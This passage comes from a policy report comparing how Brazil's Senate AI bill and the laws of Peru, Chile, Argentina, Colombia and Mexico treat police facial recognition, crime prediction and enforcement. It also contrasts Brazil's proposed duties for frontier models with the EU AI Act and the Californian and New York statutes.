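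A prosecutor would not need the ANPD's powers, because Article 13 would bind the city directly. A judge could order the removal of the 300 names within days and set a daily fine for disobedience. The city could ask the president of the state appeals court to suspend the order, claiming serious harm to public security. That claim should fail here, because searches for people with warrants would continue. It would have a better chance against an order that switched off the whole network.

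Criminal courts could act in individual cases. If an alert led guards to stop one of the 300 and they found drugs, the defence could ask the judge to exclude the evidence, since the Constitution bars evidence the state obtains unlawfully. The threat of losing convictions might change police practice faster than a fine would, but it would not help people whom the guards search and release.

The city's taxpayers would cover most of the cost. The maximum fine of R$50 million equals about five months of São Paulo's payments for Smart Sampa, and the actual fine would probably be far lower. Officials would seldom pay personally, because the law on misconduct in public office has required proof of intent since 2021. People who suffered harm could sue the city. Gomes's draft would require the judge to shift the burden of proof to the defendant when the victim lacks means or the system's workings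 make proof too difficult.

Compensation alone would not deter a city. Smart Sampa misidentified 59 people in a year. If a court awarded each of them R$5,000, the amount received by the man arrested on an outdated warrant, the total would be R$295,000, less than the system costs in a day.

### The case for this design, and for a lighter one

CGI.br supports the decentralised model and the choice of the ANPD as coordinator, because a regulator that already knows its sector can take account of that sector's particular features. This is a good argument for medicine and banking, where the regulators have inspectors and technical staff, but it won't apply to policing until the network includes a regulator for it.

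Others want a weaker central authority. Slides presented to the special committee and published by the Câmara dos Deputados propose that SIA members elect a coordinator from among themselves every two years. The SIA would harmonise rules and share good practice, while the sectoral agencies would remain sovereign. The slides also point out that some AI does not involve personal data. Software that predicts crop yields or equipment failures is an example, and such uses weaken the case for putting the ANPD in charge of everything. The argument does not apply to face searches, which use sensitive personal data by definition. The police would also face a new coordinator every two years, and some coordinators would have no experience of surveillance.

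Business critics think the bill demands too much of Brazil's institutions. An article in Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026) argues that the bill copies the EU's risk classes without the institutions the EU built to run them. It notes that the European Commission expected 5 to 15 per cent of AI systems to be high risk, while 33 per cent of start-ups in a European survey thought their products would be. The two figures are not directly comparable, because one counts systems and the other counts companies' expectations, but they do point to real uncertainty about how many systems would be high risk. The article accepts that a R$50 million limit on fines is proportionate for a multinational. It is right about the institutions, but for police systems this is a stronger reason to fund the regulator better than to loosen the rules.

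Some controls on the police already exist without an AI law. Judges see people soon after arrest, prosecutors oversee the police, internal affairs departments punish officers, and São Paulo publishes its errors. Supporters of the police can argue that these controls are enough, but judges see only the people police arrest, and São Paulo chose what to publish and could stop. Data Privacy Brasil proposes a public register of police systems, which would need few staff. If the register listed watchlist categories, it would give prosecutors and public defenders a starting point for their inquiries.

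## How Chile, Peru, Argentina, Colombia and Mexico treat the same uses

This section compares Brazil with the other five countries on four questions: whether police may identify people in public places in real time, how the law classifies crime prediction, whether police must assess a system's impact before using it, and who enforces the rules.

Only Peru has risk classes in force. CELE, a centre for freedom of expression studies in Buenos Aires, found in June that the region's other general AI bills were still before their congresses (*La regulación de la inteligencia artificial en el Perú*, 2026). El Salvador had passed a law to promote AI but had not yet written the regulations for it.

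### Peru: risk classes already in force

Peru's Law 31814 of 2023 is a short statute of principles. The details are in a regulation from the prime minister's office (Presidencia del Consejo de Ministros), the *Decreto Supremo que aprueba el Reglamento de la Ley Nº 31814* (2025). It took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the law firm Osterling's *Entró en vigencia el Reglamento sobre el uso de la Inteligencia Artificial* (2026). The regulation divides AI uses into three classes. According to the digital rights group Hiperderecho's *IA en el Perú* (2025), these are prohibited "improper" uses, high-risk uses that must meet conditions, and acceptable-risk uses, which include everything else.

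Peru's AI regulation covers public bodies, including the police. It excludes AI for defence and national security, as long as the system respects listed principles such as proportionality and accountability. Brazil's bill excludes only defence, so it would cover an intelligence agency's face searches, which Peru's regulation would largely exclude.

Article 23 prohibits live biometric identification "for the categorisation" of people in public spaces. Police could use this wording to argue that checking faces against a watchlist falls outside the ban, because it identifies people without categorising them. The exceptions suggest otherwise, because a ban that covered only sorting people into groups would not need to exempt criminal investigations. CELE also treats the article as a ban on live identification in general.

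One exception covers checks whose only purpose is to authenticate a person's digital identity. The other covers the preliminary investigation of serious crimes, among them:

- aggravated homicide, contract killing, serious injury and femicide;
- kidnapping, human trafficking and sexual exploitation, including searches for missing people that help investigate such crimes;
- aggravated robbery and extortion;
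- drug trafficking, money laundering, illegal mining and organised crime;
- crimes against the public administration.

Police need no judge's approval for any of these, and the regulation doesn't limit how long a search lasts or the area it covers. CELE warns that police could use the exceptions at protests if the participants were under investigation for a listed crime. That would be fairly easy because the last item on the list is crimes against the public administration, which in Peru's Penal Code include violence against officials and resisting authority. The regulation defines "serious" only by giving the list, which would weaken a defence argument that the exception covers only serious crimes.

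Peru's text is stricter than Brazil's on outstanding warrants, however. A preliminary investigation is the first stage of a criminal case, when prosecutors and police look for evidence, so it does not include finding a convicted person who has run away. Read literally, the regulation therefore prohibits the use that accounts for most facial recognition arrests in Brazil. It would also prohibit a live search for a missing child if nobody suspected a crime.

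A separate clause prohibits mass surveillance that has no legal basis or that affects fundamental rights disproportionately. CELE objects that Congress can easily supply a legal basis, and it wants a judge to approve such surveillance in advance. The objection is sound, but the clause still prohibits surveillance authorised by statute if its effects on those rights are disproportionate. Brazil's AI bill has no equivalent clause.

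Article 23 also prohibits predicting that a person will commit a crime from a profile or personality assessment. A parole score built from a prisoner's history would probably be illegal. The ban does not cover maps of likely crime locations and, unlike Brazil's, does not mention groups. Another paragraph allows software that helps people assess someone's involvement in a past crime, provided it relies on objective, verifiable facts, has human oversight and can be audited. This separates investigating a past crime from predicting a future one more clearly than the Senate text does.

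Peru's high-risk list has no entry for policing. It covers schools, hiring, credit, health care and social programmes, and it lists emotion recognition only at work and in education. A police system can qualify only under a final catch-all entry. The use must endanger life, liberty or other fundamental rights, and it must also either be very likely to discriminate or be very hard for people to supervise. Facial recognition should meet both conditions, but the police force makes that judgement itself and does not have to ask the government for a ruling. Peru's rules therefore have the same gap as the Brazilian bill over permitted live searches.

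Public bodies must carry out an impact assessment before they develop or introduce a high-risk system. For private companies it is voluntary. The regulation does not require publication. It also phases in these duties:

- National bodies, including the Interior Ministry and its police, had until September 2026.
- Regional governments have until September 2027.
- Larger municipalities have until September 2028.
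- For the smallest classes of municipality the duties are optional.

The timetable affects many street cameras because municipalities run them. O'Hara (2026) reported in *Nuevo Centro de monitoreo en Breña presenta cámaras con inteligencia artificial* that the Lima district of Breña opened a monitoring centre in September 2026 with 40 smart cameras and planned to have 200 by the end of the year. Breña does not have to assess the cameras' impact until at least September 2028, but the bans in Article 23 have applied to it since January.

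The transparency duties for high-risk systems apply to public bodies as well as private companies, because the regulation defines developers and deployers to include public bodies and sets deadlines for them to comply. The text therefore does not support CELE's further claim that these duties fall mainly on private companies. Their real weakness is that they require informing a system's "users", and a pedestrian whose face a camera scans is probably not a user under the regulation's definition. The specific rule on human oversight of high-risk systems lists health, education, justice, finance and basic services but not security.

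Peru's AI law is enforced by the Secretariat of Government and Digital Transformation, an office under the prime minister. It can request information, issue technical alerts and receive public complaints, but it cannot impose fines. It reports officials who break the rules to the comptroller general and refers other violations to the competent authority. A bill published by the Congreso de la República would make breaches of the law subject to inspection and penalties under each sector's own rules. Implementation has started. For instance, the tax agency, SUNAT, has adopted the internal AI policy that the regulation requires, titled *Política de uso seguro, responsable y ético*. No sanction over a police system appears to have become public.

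Meanwhile, President Keiko Fujimori's administration is expanding surveillance in Peru. It plans a monitoring centre modelled on Shenzhen, China, which uses drones, robots and AI to detect crimes in real time. China is contributing US$22 million, according to Correo's *Perú implementará centro de monitoreo inteligente con IA y drones* (2026). In October, Congress let the government legislate by decree for 90 days on public security, including organised crime and intelligence, according to Gestión's *Oficializan facultades legislativas al Ejecutivo en seguridad ciudadana y fenómeno El Niño* (2026).

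One result is Legislative Decree 1749, which brings AI and predictive analysis to migration control and lets seven institutions share alerts on arrest warrants, criminal records, forged documents and travel, according to *Gobierno usará inteligencia artificial para detectar y prevenir delitos en control migratorio* (2026) by the state news agency Andina. Flagging a forged passport raises no difficulty under Article 23, but scoring individual travellers by how likely they are to offend would. However, a legislative decree has the rank of a statute and outranks the AI regulation, so the government can use one to override its own ban or to give a surveillance system the legal basis that Article 23 requires. Brazil's bans would be in a statute, so a minister could not do the same there.

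### Chile: a ban that the government wants to rewrite

Chile's AI bill is at about the same stage as Brazil's. President Gabriel Boric's government sent the original text, *Proyecto de ley de inteligencia artificial* (Ministerio Secretaría General de la Presidencia, 2024), to Congress in May 2024. The Chamber of Deputies merged it with an earlier bill from its own members, approved the combined bill and sent it to the Senate (CADE Project, *Chile's Artificial Intelligence Regulation Bill Advances to the Senate*).

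Chile's bill has four levels of risk. In its opinion for Congress, the Poder Judicial, Chile's judiciary, said that Article 6 lists live remote biometric identification in public places among the unacceptable uses. The Senate's summary, in CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley*, mentions "very qualified" exceptions and does not name crime prediction among the bans. Systems used for public order would face strict limits and heavier duties, so crime prediction would most naturally fall there, one level below where Brazil and Peru place it. A new supervisory institution could audit high-risk systems and impose fines of up to 20,000 monthly tax units, roughly 1.4 billion pesos.

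Chile may replace this bill. José Antonio Kast succeeded Boric in March 2026, and his science minister, Ximena Lincolao, called the bill "incongruous". T13's *El radical cambio que prepara Kast al proyecto de ley* (2026) reported that she planned to replace all of it with a text that drew on the approaches of the United States and Singapore instead of Europe's. By October the plan was for a more flexible bill with no risk categories, as Cooperativa's *Lincolao llama a dejar el miedo en debate de la IA* (2026) reported. Experts consulted by Corvalán (2026), in *Las advertencias que asoman con el giro del gobierno*, thought the challenge would be to cut bureaucracy without leaving rights unprotected.

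Technical, legal and budgetary objections from the presidency's legislative ministry, the president's advisers and the finance ministry then slowed the minister's draft. The finance ministry objected to a tax break that would let technology firms write off investments at once (Cooperativa's *"Pasada de máquina" de Lincolao a la ley de IA* (2026)). In November the Senate's science committee, without waiting any longer, unanimously approved the existing bill in general terms. It set a provisional deadline of 4 December for amendments, including the government's. The full Senate had not yet voted.

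*Ley de inteligencia artificial* (Amunátegui, Aránguiz and Jara, 2025), from the Catholic University, offered a critical analysis of the bill's design before the new government took office. If senators remove the risk categories, they could still keep the ban on live identification as a separate article. If they do not, Chile will have no specific rule on police face searches. The Chamber would have to accept the Senate's changes or send the dispute to a joint committee of both houses, so its ban could still be restored.

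The more immediate change is Law 21.719, a data protection law that Congress passed in 2024 and that was due to take effect on 1 December 2026. It creates Chile's first data protection agency and treats biometric data as sensitive. It also requires an impact assessment when processing creates a high risk. One of its examples is the systematic monitoring of publicly accessible areas, which would include a network of street cameras.

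It is less clear how fully Chile's law binds the police. The law sets a special regime for data that public bodies process to prevent, investigate or prosecute crimes. This regime relaxes the ordinary rules but still requires those bodies to act within their legal functions and follow the law's principles. A municipality that runs its own cameras would find it harder than the national police to claim that regime. The agency can also fine the head of a public body a share of their monthly salary, and few Brazilian officials face a similar penalty.

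### Argentina: a city system that judges stopped

Argentina has no general AI law, but it has the region's most instructive court case, which concerns Buenos Aires's Fugitive Facial Recognition System. The city's justice and security ministry approved the system in 2019 through Resolution 398. Cameras compared passers-by with photographs of people on the national register of arrest warrants. Brazilian cities use facial recognition in much the same way, and that use would fall under exception (d) of Brazil's AI bill. In 2020 the Buenos Aires legislature added the system to the city's public security law, along with a "preventive" system and a "forensic" one.

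ODIA, a group that studies technology and law, challenged the resolution and the law through an *amparo*, a fast procedure for protecting constitutional rights. CELS, a human rights organisation, joined the case. The first judge refused to suspend the system, the appeals court disagreed, and the case went to another judge, Roberto Gallardo, according to La Nación's *Reconocimiento facial* (2022).

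Gallardo suspended the system in April 2022, although officials had told him it was already switched off (Juzgado de 1ª Instancia de Buenos Aires, 2022). He reasoned that restarting it could seriously harm people's rights, while suspending a system that was not running would not harm the public. La Nación's *La justicia obligó al gobierno porteño a suspender el sistema* reported that he also called the city's conduct "illegitimate and arbitrary" over the detention of a woman who should not have been on the list of fugitives.

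The most serious finding was that the city had gained access to the biometric data of millions of people whom nobody was looking for, including politicians, trade unionists, judges and journalists (El Marplatense's *La Justicia detectó el uso irregular de datos biométricos en CABA*). A watchlist of fugitives did not require this data. The Ministerio Público Fiscal (2023), the federal prosecution service, later traced the agreements behind the data, from the city's entry into a federal biometric system in 2012 to a further agreement signed in February 2019, two months before the cameras began searching for fugitives.

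The city won Gallardo's removal from the case in July 2022. His successor, Elena Liberatori, reached much the same result in September, in *O.D.I.A. y otros contra GCBA sobre amparo* (2022). She based her judgment largely on failures of oversight. The city had not adopted safeguards against the risks the system posed, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Judge declares Buenos Aires' Fugitive Facial Recognition System Unconstitutional*. The rules gave outside bodies a role in checking the system, but that oversight did not work in practice.

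The claimants also used the system's own results. *Revés judicial para el Gran Hermano porteño* (Canal Abierto, 2023) reported that 141 of the 1,648 people detained, or 8.6 per cent, had no warrant against them. In São Paulo, guards and police released 229 of the 2,580 people they stopped after an alert, or 8.9 per cent. The two cities count differently, so the match may be partly luck, but it suggests that unusual inaccuracy was not the reason Buenos Aires lost in court. The best-known victim, Guillermo Ibarrola, spent six days in custody in 2019 because a court had entered his identity number instead of another man's, an error that no face-matching software could have prevented.

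On 28 April 2023 the appeals court upheld the ruling because, according to CELS's *The Court of Appeals of the City of Buenos Aires* (2023), the city had operated the system outside the law that regulated it and without oversight. The judges did not hold that every use of live facial recognition is unconstitutional, and the city may restart the system once it meets a series of requirements.

In February 2024 a court kept Buenos Aires' facial recognition network suspended because the parties could not agree on how to audit it. The court told the city and the groups ODIA, CELS and Vía Libre to work out a framework and a budget, according to Biometric Update's *Buenos Aires' controversial facial recognition network remains in limbo*. The network was still suspended at the end of 2025.

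The ruling binds only the city. Several provinces were adopting similar systems by then, as Brodersen (2025) reported in *Reconocimiento facial*. The national government has gone further. In July 2024, the Security Ministry's Resolution 710 created a unit to apply AI to security. Its tasks include patrolling social networks, searching live camera images for wanted people, and analysing past crime data with machine learning to predict future crimes. No Argentine law puts these tasks in a risk class. Amnistía Internacional's *Estado de vigilancia* (2026) examines the government's purchases of surveillance technology, its security reforms, their chilling effect on protest, and the responsibilities of Clearview AI, an American company that built its face database from images on the internet.

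Argentina's 2000 data protection law lets police process data without consent only as far as their legal duties strictly require, and it imposes no general duty to assess impact. The courts have been more important for police cameras than the regulator, the Agency for Access to Public Information. A bill published by the Cámara de Diputados de la Nación (2025) would require independent audits of the accuracy and bias of police facial recognition. It would cover national bodies and their suppliers, but provinces and the capital only if they chose to join, so it might not reach the fastest-growing systems.

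### Colombia: guidance, and a regulator that cannot fine the police

Colombia has no AI law in force. The Senate's Bill 043 of 2025, which the science ministry drafted, sorts AI by risk. CELE listed it as under discussion in June 2026, a month before a new Congress took office. Under Article 162 of the Constitution, an unfinished bill carries over to the next annual session only if it has passed its first debate, and no bill can last more than two sessions. If Bill 043 passed its first debate in time, Congress has until June 2027 to pass it; if it did not, its supporters have to start again.

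Until then, police use of facial recognition and crime prediction depends on the Constitution, general police powers and the data protection law, Law 1581 of 2012. None of these specifically bans or permits live identification. In Circular 002 on AI, issued in August 2024, the data protection authority, the Superintendence of Industry and Commerce (SIC), asks anyone who processes personal data with AI to show that the processing is suitable, necessary and proportionate, and to take precautions when the possible harm is uncertain. The SIC also calls for a privacy impact study before the design of a system likely to put people's data at high risk.

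The circular's questions would suit a police camera project well, but the law limits their effect. Law 1581 exempts databases kept for national security, defence and intelligence from most of its rules, although its principles still apply. The SIC can fine only private bodies, so when a public authority breaks the law, the SIC has to send the case to the Procuraduría, the office that disciplines public officials. This resembles Brazil's present position, where the ANPD can tell a police force what it ought to do but cannot fine it.

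In 2025 Colombia's Constitutional Court recognised a principle of algorithmic transparency and ordered the release of the source code of CoronApp, the government's Covid-19 app. Someone whom police stopped after a false match could use that precedent to ask how the software worked, but the police would object on security grounds, which the makers of a health app could not do as easily.

### Mexico: more data and no independent regulator

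Mexico has no general AI law either, and it has legislated in the opposite direction from Brazil. In July 2025 its Congress passed security laws that make it much easier for the state to identify people and combine records about them.

A Mexican reform turned the CURP, the population code that people use in dealings with the state, into an identity document with a photograph and fingerprints. Congress linked it to the search for missing people, more than 120,000 of whom are registered in Mexico. Families of the missing have complained for years that one office holds an unidentified body while another searches for the person. A single identity platform now lets the authorities look for a missing person's data across many databases, and public and private bodies must give access to relevant records. The platform also gives the state a uniform biometric record of most of the population, which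 Brazilian police forces still lack.

The second measure, a law on investigation and intelligence for public security, links registers such as those for vehicles, phones and biometrics through a central intelligence platform and lets security agencies search them. Critics object that it does not require a judge's approval for each search. These laws have no counterpart to Brazil's Article 13. They do not ban live facial recognition or assign crime prediction to a risk class, so police need only show that they have legal authority and respect constitutional rights.

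Mexico's Supreme Court has enforced those rights before. In April 2022 it struck down a national register that would have required mobile phone users to hand over biometric data, because the intrusion on privacy was out of proportion to the aim of fighting crime. A challenge to the 2025 laws could rely on that ruling. But a 2024 reform of the *amparo* procedure bars judges from suspending a law for everyone while they consider a challenge, so an interim order could not protect every passer-by, as one did in Buenos Aires.

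Mexico also abolished its independent regulator for data protection and access to information, INAI, through a constitutional reform in December 2024. In March 2025, new laws gave INAI's data protection work to the Anti-Corruption and Good Governance Ministry. The law for public bodies still requires an impact assessment before intensive processing of personal data, but exempts cases where the assessment would compromise the purpose of the system. Police forces can easily invoke that exemption. If they do not, their assessments go to a minister in the same cabinet as the security minister.

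The government defended the change as a way to save money and end duplication. Brazil, by contrast, has made the ANPD a regulatory agency.

### *CAJAR v. Colombia* and control over intelligence files

In *Members of the José Alvear Restrepo Lawyers' Collective v. Colombia* (*CAJAR v. Colombia*), a judgment dated 18 October 2023, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights set a standard that reaches all six countries. The Collective is a group of Colombian human rights lawyers. State agencies, above all the now dissolved intelligence department DAS, spied on its members for years, intercepted their communications, and kept files on their families, finances and movements. Members received threats, and some went into exile.

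The Court held Colombia responsible and, for the first time, recognised informational self-determination as a right in itself under the American Convention on Human Rights. This right lets people know what data the state holds about them and have it corrected, updated or deleted. The Court accepted that states need intelligence services and may keep some files secret for a time, but secrecy must be the exception and the law must give people an effective procedure for requesting their data. Intelligence work must have a clear legal basis and a legitimate aim, be proportionate, and be subject to independent oversight. A judge must authorise the more invasive methods, such as intercepting communications, in advance.

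Only Colombia has to carry out the Court's orders in the case. But Brazil, Chile, Peru, Argentina and Mexico have also ratified the Convention and accepted the Court's jurisdiction, and the Court expects judges in every member state to follow its interpretation. The judgment raises the most doubt about Mexico's intelligence law and Peru's national security exclusion, since neither clearly requires a judge's approval where the Court would.

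The judgment has some force in Brazil. Since 2008 the Supreme Court has ranked human rights treaties above ordinary statutes, and in 2022 the National Council of Justice recommended that judges follow the Inter-American Court's case law. An AI law would be an ordinary statute, so a court could refuse to apply a provision that conflicted with the Convention. The judgment is most clearly useful against intelligence systems such as Córtex, where people lack the LGPD's ordinary right of access. Brazilians already have *habeas data*, a constitutional action to see and correct official records about themselves. *CAJAR* strengthens that action against blanket claims of secrecy. It would also help a person whom police keep stopping because of an outdated warrant.

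*CAJAR* is a much weaker argument against live cameras. The Court was dealing with spies who followed particular people for years, whereas a city that checks a face against a list of warrants and deletes it a second later keeps no file on anyone. If the city stored where each person walked, its records would closely resemble the Colombian files. *CAJAR* therefore gives Brazilian courts a good reason to limit the storage and reuse of face data, but only a modest one to require a judge's approval for every live search.

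### The six countries compared

The table gives the position in early December 2026. For Brazil and Chile it describes bills that one house has passed.

| Country | Status | Live identification by police | Crime prediction | Impact assessment | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Bill waiting in the Chamber | Banned, with four exceptions, including any arrest warrant | Banned for individuals and groups | Required for high-risk systems and, on the better reading, for biometric identification by public bodies | Network led by the ANPD, with unclear power over the police |
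| Peru | Regulation in force since January 2026 | Banned, except to investigate listed crimes or authenticate identity; no judge needed | Banned for individuals, if based on profiles or personality | Required of public bodies for high-risk systems, with deadlines up to 2028 | Office under the prime minister, which refers cases to others |
| Chile | Bill in the Senate; government wants to replace it | Banned, with narrow exceptions | Not named among the main bans; probably high risk | Under the new data protection law, with a special regime for police | New data agency; the AI bill adds a supervisor with fines |
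| Argentina | No general AI law | No national ban; Buenos Aires's system suspended by court order since 2022 | No risk class; a ministry unit has it as a task | No general duty | Mainly the courts |
| Colombia | No AI law; Bill 043 depends on the new Congress | No specific rule | No specific rule | Recommended by the SIC for high-risk data processing | SIC, which must refer public bodies to the Procuraduría |
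| Mexico | No general AI law | No specific rule | No specific rule | Required for intensive data processing, with a broad exemption | A ministry, since the abolition of INAI |

Of the differences in the text of the rules, the treatment of warrants would affect the most people. A warrant justifies a live search under Brazil's bill, but Peru's regulation, read literally, does not allow this. Brazil's bill has the widest ban on prediction of the six countries, and it is the only one whose published text requires a judge's prior approval for at least some live searches. Chile's exceptions might prove as strict, but the Senate could still rewrite them.

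Colombia's text is less detailed than Peru's, but if a police force broke the rules, the supervising office in either country would probably write a report and send it to another authority. Mexico's rules on impact assessment look respectable as written, but they are weak because of who reads the assessments.

The difference between Buenos Aires and São Paulo is almost entirely in enforcement. Both cities checked passers-by against a list of warrants, and in both a judge ordered a halt over risks to rights. São Paulo's appeals court lifted the order within days. In Buenos Aires, the appeals court upheld the ruling, and the cameras were still off more than three years after the first suspension. Neither country had an AI law at the time. The outcomes may have differed partly because the São Paulo judge was stopping a tender, when harm was still only predicted, while the judges in Argentina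 had evidence of wrongful detentions and of data requests about millions of people. The access log in Article 23 of Brazil's bill would create similar evidence, if prosecutors and public defenders could see it.

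## What the comparison suggests about rules for frontier AI

Brazil, Peru and Chile have all written classes for AI uses that resemble the EU's. This is weak evidence that they will also adopt the EU's rules for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Rules on police cameras and rules on frontier models apply to different people and address different concerns.

### Rules on uses and rules on models

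A rule on uses governs what someone does with AI. For example, the ban on live identification in Article 13 binds a city that connects its cameras to a watchlist, whichever software it bought. A rule on models applies to the company that builds a general-purpose system, before anyone has decided what to do with it, and may require the company to test whether the model could help someone attack a power grid, to publish its safety plans or to report accidents. Recital 5 of the AI Act (European Union, 2024) connects the risks of AI with its application, its use and its level of technological development. Police rules deal with application and use, while frontier rules deal mostly with the level of development.

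A regulator also needs different evidence for a frontier model, which it judges from tests of what the model can do, than for a camera network, which it judges from counts of alerts, stops and invalid warrants. For the model, it also needs engineers who can tell whether the developer ran the tests properly. Police forces and interior ministries lobby over cameras, while technology companies, trade negotiators and copyright holders lobby over models.

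Countries can agree about the risks of frontier AI while disagreeing about police surveillance. Brazil, Chile, China, the United States and the EU all signed the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, a non-binding statement on the risks of frontier AI, even though China's police use facial recognition far more freely than EU law would allow. California let its three-year ban on facial recognition in police body cameras expire in January 2023, then passed a law on frontier models in 2025.

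Some bans on uses reach the companies that build models. In *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil*, Zanatta and Rielli (2024) cite the death of a 14-year-old American who had compulsively used a chatbot that imitated a television character. They think Article 13 would prohibit distributing models that imitate characters and encourage harmful behaviour. But Article 13 does not mention distribution or require anyone to test a model's abilities.

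### What the Senate text requires of model developers

Face-matching software does not meet the bill's definition of either a general-purpose system or generative AI. The bill defines a general-purpose system as one based on a model trained on large-scale data and able to do many different tasks, including some that its developers did not train it for. It defines generative AI as a model built to produce or significantly change text, images, audio, video or code.

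Under Article 29, the developer of a general-purpose and generative system must carry out a preliminary assessment of its risks, including any systemic risk. The assessment is optional for everyone else, even the police. If the developer finds a systemic risk, Article 30 sets further duties, which it must meet before it releases the system commercially. In Gomes's draft of 3 December 2024, the developer must:

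- describe the model, and write technical documentation and instructions that other companies can understand;
- document its tests for reasonably foreseeable risks, and the risks it could not reduce;
- use only data that it collected and processed lawfully;
- publish a summary of the training data;
- design the system to use less energy and fewer resources.

These duties apply even if the developer releases the model under an open-source licence. Developers that let other companies build on their models must also help those companies reduce risks and respect people's rights. A Brazilian firm that sold the police a phone-analysis tool built on a foreign model could use this rule to ask how the model performed in tests.

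Article 30 depends on a vague definition of systemic risk, which covers potential negative effects of a general-purpose and generative system with a significant impact on individual and social fundamental rights. The bill sets no threshold for computing power and lists no dangerous capabilities, so two companies with similar models could reach opposite conclusions. The ANPD, with the other regulators, could simplify or waive the duties according to the risk and the state of the art, but it would do better to publish criteria for recognising systemic risk first.

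The draft also contained a stronger duty, which required developers of generative systems to take measures, before selling them, to identify, analyse and reduce foreseeable risks to fundamental rights, the environment, freedom of expression and the integrity of information. Gomes deleted that article on 5 December. The minutes, Senado Federal's *Ata da 24ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial* (2024), record his explanation that the bill must never be used against freedom of expression. But the deletion also removed protection for other rights and the environment. On a literal reading of what remains, a developer could document a serious risk, state that it had found no way to reduce it, and release the model anyway. Article 23 would require a police force in the same position to stop using its high-risk system.

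Senators Mecias de Jesus, Izalci Lucas and Laércio Oliveira wanted to narrow the model duties further, to systems in the high-risk class. Gomes refused because the duties already applied only where there was systemic risk.

In the last round of committee amendments, 12 concerned copyright and four concerned the duties of general-purpose models. As Zanatta and Rielli describe the committee's text, developers would have to disclose which protected works they used, let rights holders refuse, and pay those who live in Brazil. Non-commercial research by universities, libraries and museums would be exempt. In November 2026, Caldero's *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (2026) still listed payment among the bill's requirements. IAB Nacional's *Indicação 76/2026* (2026) considers the possibility that the Chamber will delete the whole copyright section, Articles 62 to 66. That would leave developers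 with mainly documentation duties.

### The EU's rules and the American state laws

The EU AI Act sets two levels of duties for developers of general-purpose models. All of them must document their models, publish a summary of the training data and adopt a copyright policy, with some exemptions for open-source models. Developers of models with systemic risk have further duties. The European Commission describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The Act presumes a model has such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, and the Commission can also designate models below that level.

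| | Senate text | EU AI Act | California, SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Bill | Model duties since August 2025; Commission enforcement since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 |
| Models covered | General-purpose and generative systems with systemic risk | All general-purpose models, with extra duties for systemic risk | More than 10^26 training operations, with most duties limited to developers with revenue above US$500 million |
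| Harm in view | Significant effects on fundamental rights | Large-scale effects on health, safety, public security, rights or society | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over US$1 billion in damage, from specified causes |
| Testing | Document tests | Evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave | Publish a risk framework and summaries of risk assessments |
| Reducing risk | Document risks that remain | Assess and reduce systemic risks | Follow the published framework |
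| Serious incidents | General duty, with details left to regulators | Report without undue delay | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life |
| Protection against theft | No specific rule for models | Adequate cybersecurity | The framework must cover it |
| Training data | Published summary and payment for protected works | Published summary and copyright policy | Not covered by this law |
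| Highest fine | R$50 million per infraction, about US$9 million | 3 per cent of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | US$1 million per violation |
| Enforcer | ANPD, as residual regulator | The Commission, through its AI Office | The state's attorney general |

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025. As later amended, it closely follows California's law. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, raises the maximum fine to US$3 million for repeat violations, and creates an office in the state's financial regulator. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

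Because their thresholds differ, the three laws can treat the same model differently. If a company used 4 × 10^25 operations to train a model, the EU would presume systemic risk, California's law would not apply, and the model's status in Brazil would depend on the company's own assessment. The laws also cover different harms. A model that helped someone make a biological weapon should count under all three. A chatbot that gave millions of people worse advice because of their race might count as a systemic risk in Brazil, but it would not count as a catastrophic risk in California.

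California also requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from models they use only inside the company, and to send summaries to the state's emergency services office. The duties in Brazil's Senate text begin at commercial release, and the bill exempts research and development before then. A company could therefore run a very capable model internally for a year without having to report to the ANPD.

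The American laws are a less secure template than they look. In December 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Brazil also negotiates trade with the federal government, which California and New York cannot force to adopt their rules.

### The case for convergence

The law firm Campos Thomaz's memo *Projeto de lei sobre inteligência artificial no Brasil* (2023) described the original bill as largely inspired by European legislation. The Senate's chapter on models also borrowed from Europe, since systemic risk, training data summaries, documentation for other companies and codes of practice all appear in the EU AI Act. These overlaps are better evidence about frontier rules than the shared risk classes, because they also concern rules for models.

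Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, calls the spread of EU regulation the "Brussels effect". Companies that sell in Europe often find it cheaper to follow one strict standard everywhere, and may then want other countries to adopt it. Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung argued in a 2022 report that parts of the EU's AI regime would probably spread in both ways. The argument suits frontier models well, because a developer sells the same model in many countries and can send the ANPD much of the documentation it has already written for the Commission. It applies less well to a police camera network, which stays in one city and whose operator has no European customers.

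Data protection offers a precedent. In January 2026 the EU and Brazil recognised each other's data protection as adequate, which lets companies transfer personal data between them without special contracts. Argentina has had EU recognition since 2003. The prospect of recognition gives countries a commercial reason to keep their law and their regulator close to Europe's. But Brazil's data protection law, the LGPD, largely excludes police work, so recognition puts little pressure on the country to change its rules on cameras.

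The AI Act offers no equivalent reward. Even if a Brazilian AI law matched it article for article, Brazilian companies would still have to meet the EU's requirements separately. Gomes's draft would let regulators sign mutual recognition agreements with foreign accreditation bodies so that Brazil could accept assessments made abroad, which would save companies some duplicated work.

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, is the first binding international treaty on AI. The EU, the United Kingdom and the United States signed on the first day. Argentina, Mexico and Peru took part in the negotiations but did not sign then, and Uruguay later became the first Latin American signatory. Brazil can ask to join even though it is not a member of the Council. The treaty takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council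 members.

The convention could bring countries' rules on AI uses closer together. It requires states to assess AI's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, to give people a way to challenge harmful decisions, and to consider banning some uses. It exempts national security and lets each state choose how to deal with private companies not acting for a public body. It contains no testing duty specific to frontier models, so a country could ratify it without having anything like Article 30.

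### The case against

Security exceptions tend to widen as bills advance, as they did when the Senate rewrote the rules on live identification. An earlier committee report published by the Senado Federal describes two amendments by Mecias de Jesus that would have gone further. One would have deleted the ban on live identification, and the other would have lifted the governance duties on public bodies where those duties endangered security. Neither is among the amendments the committee accepted on 5 December, so the widening had limits.

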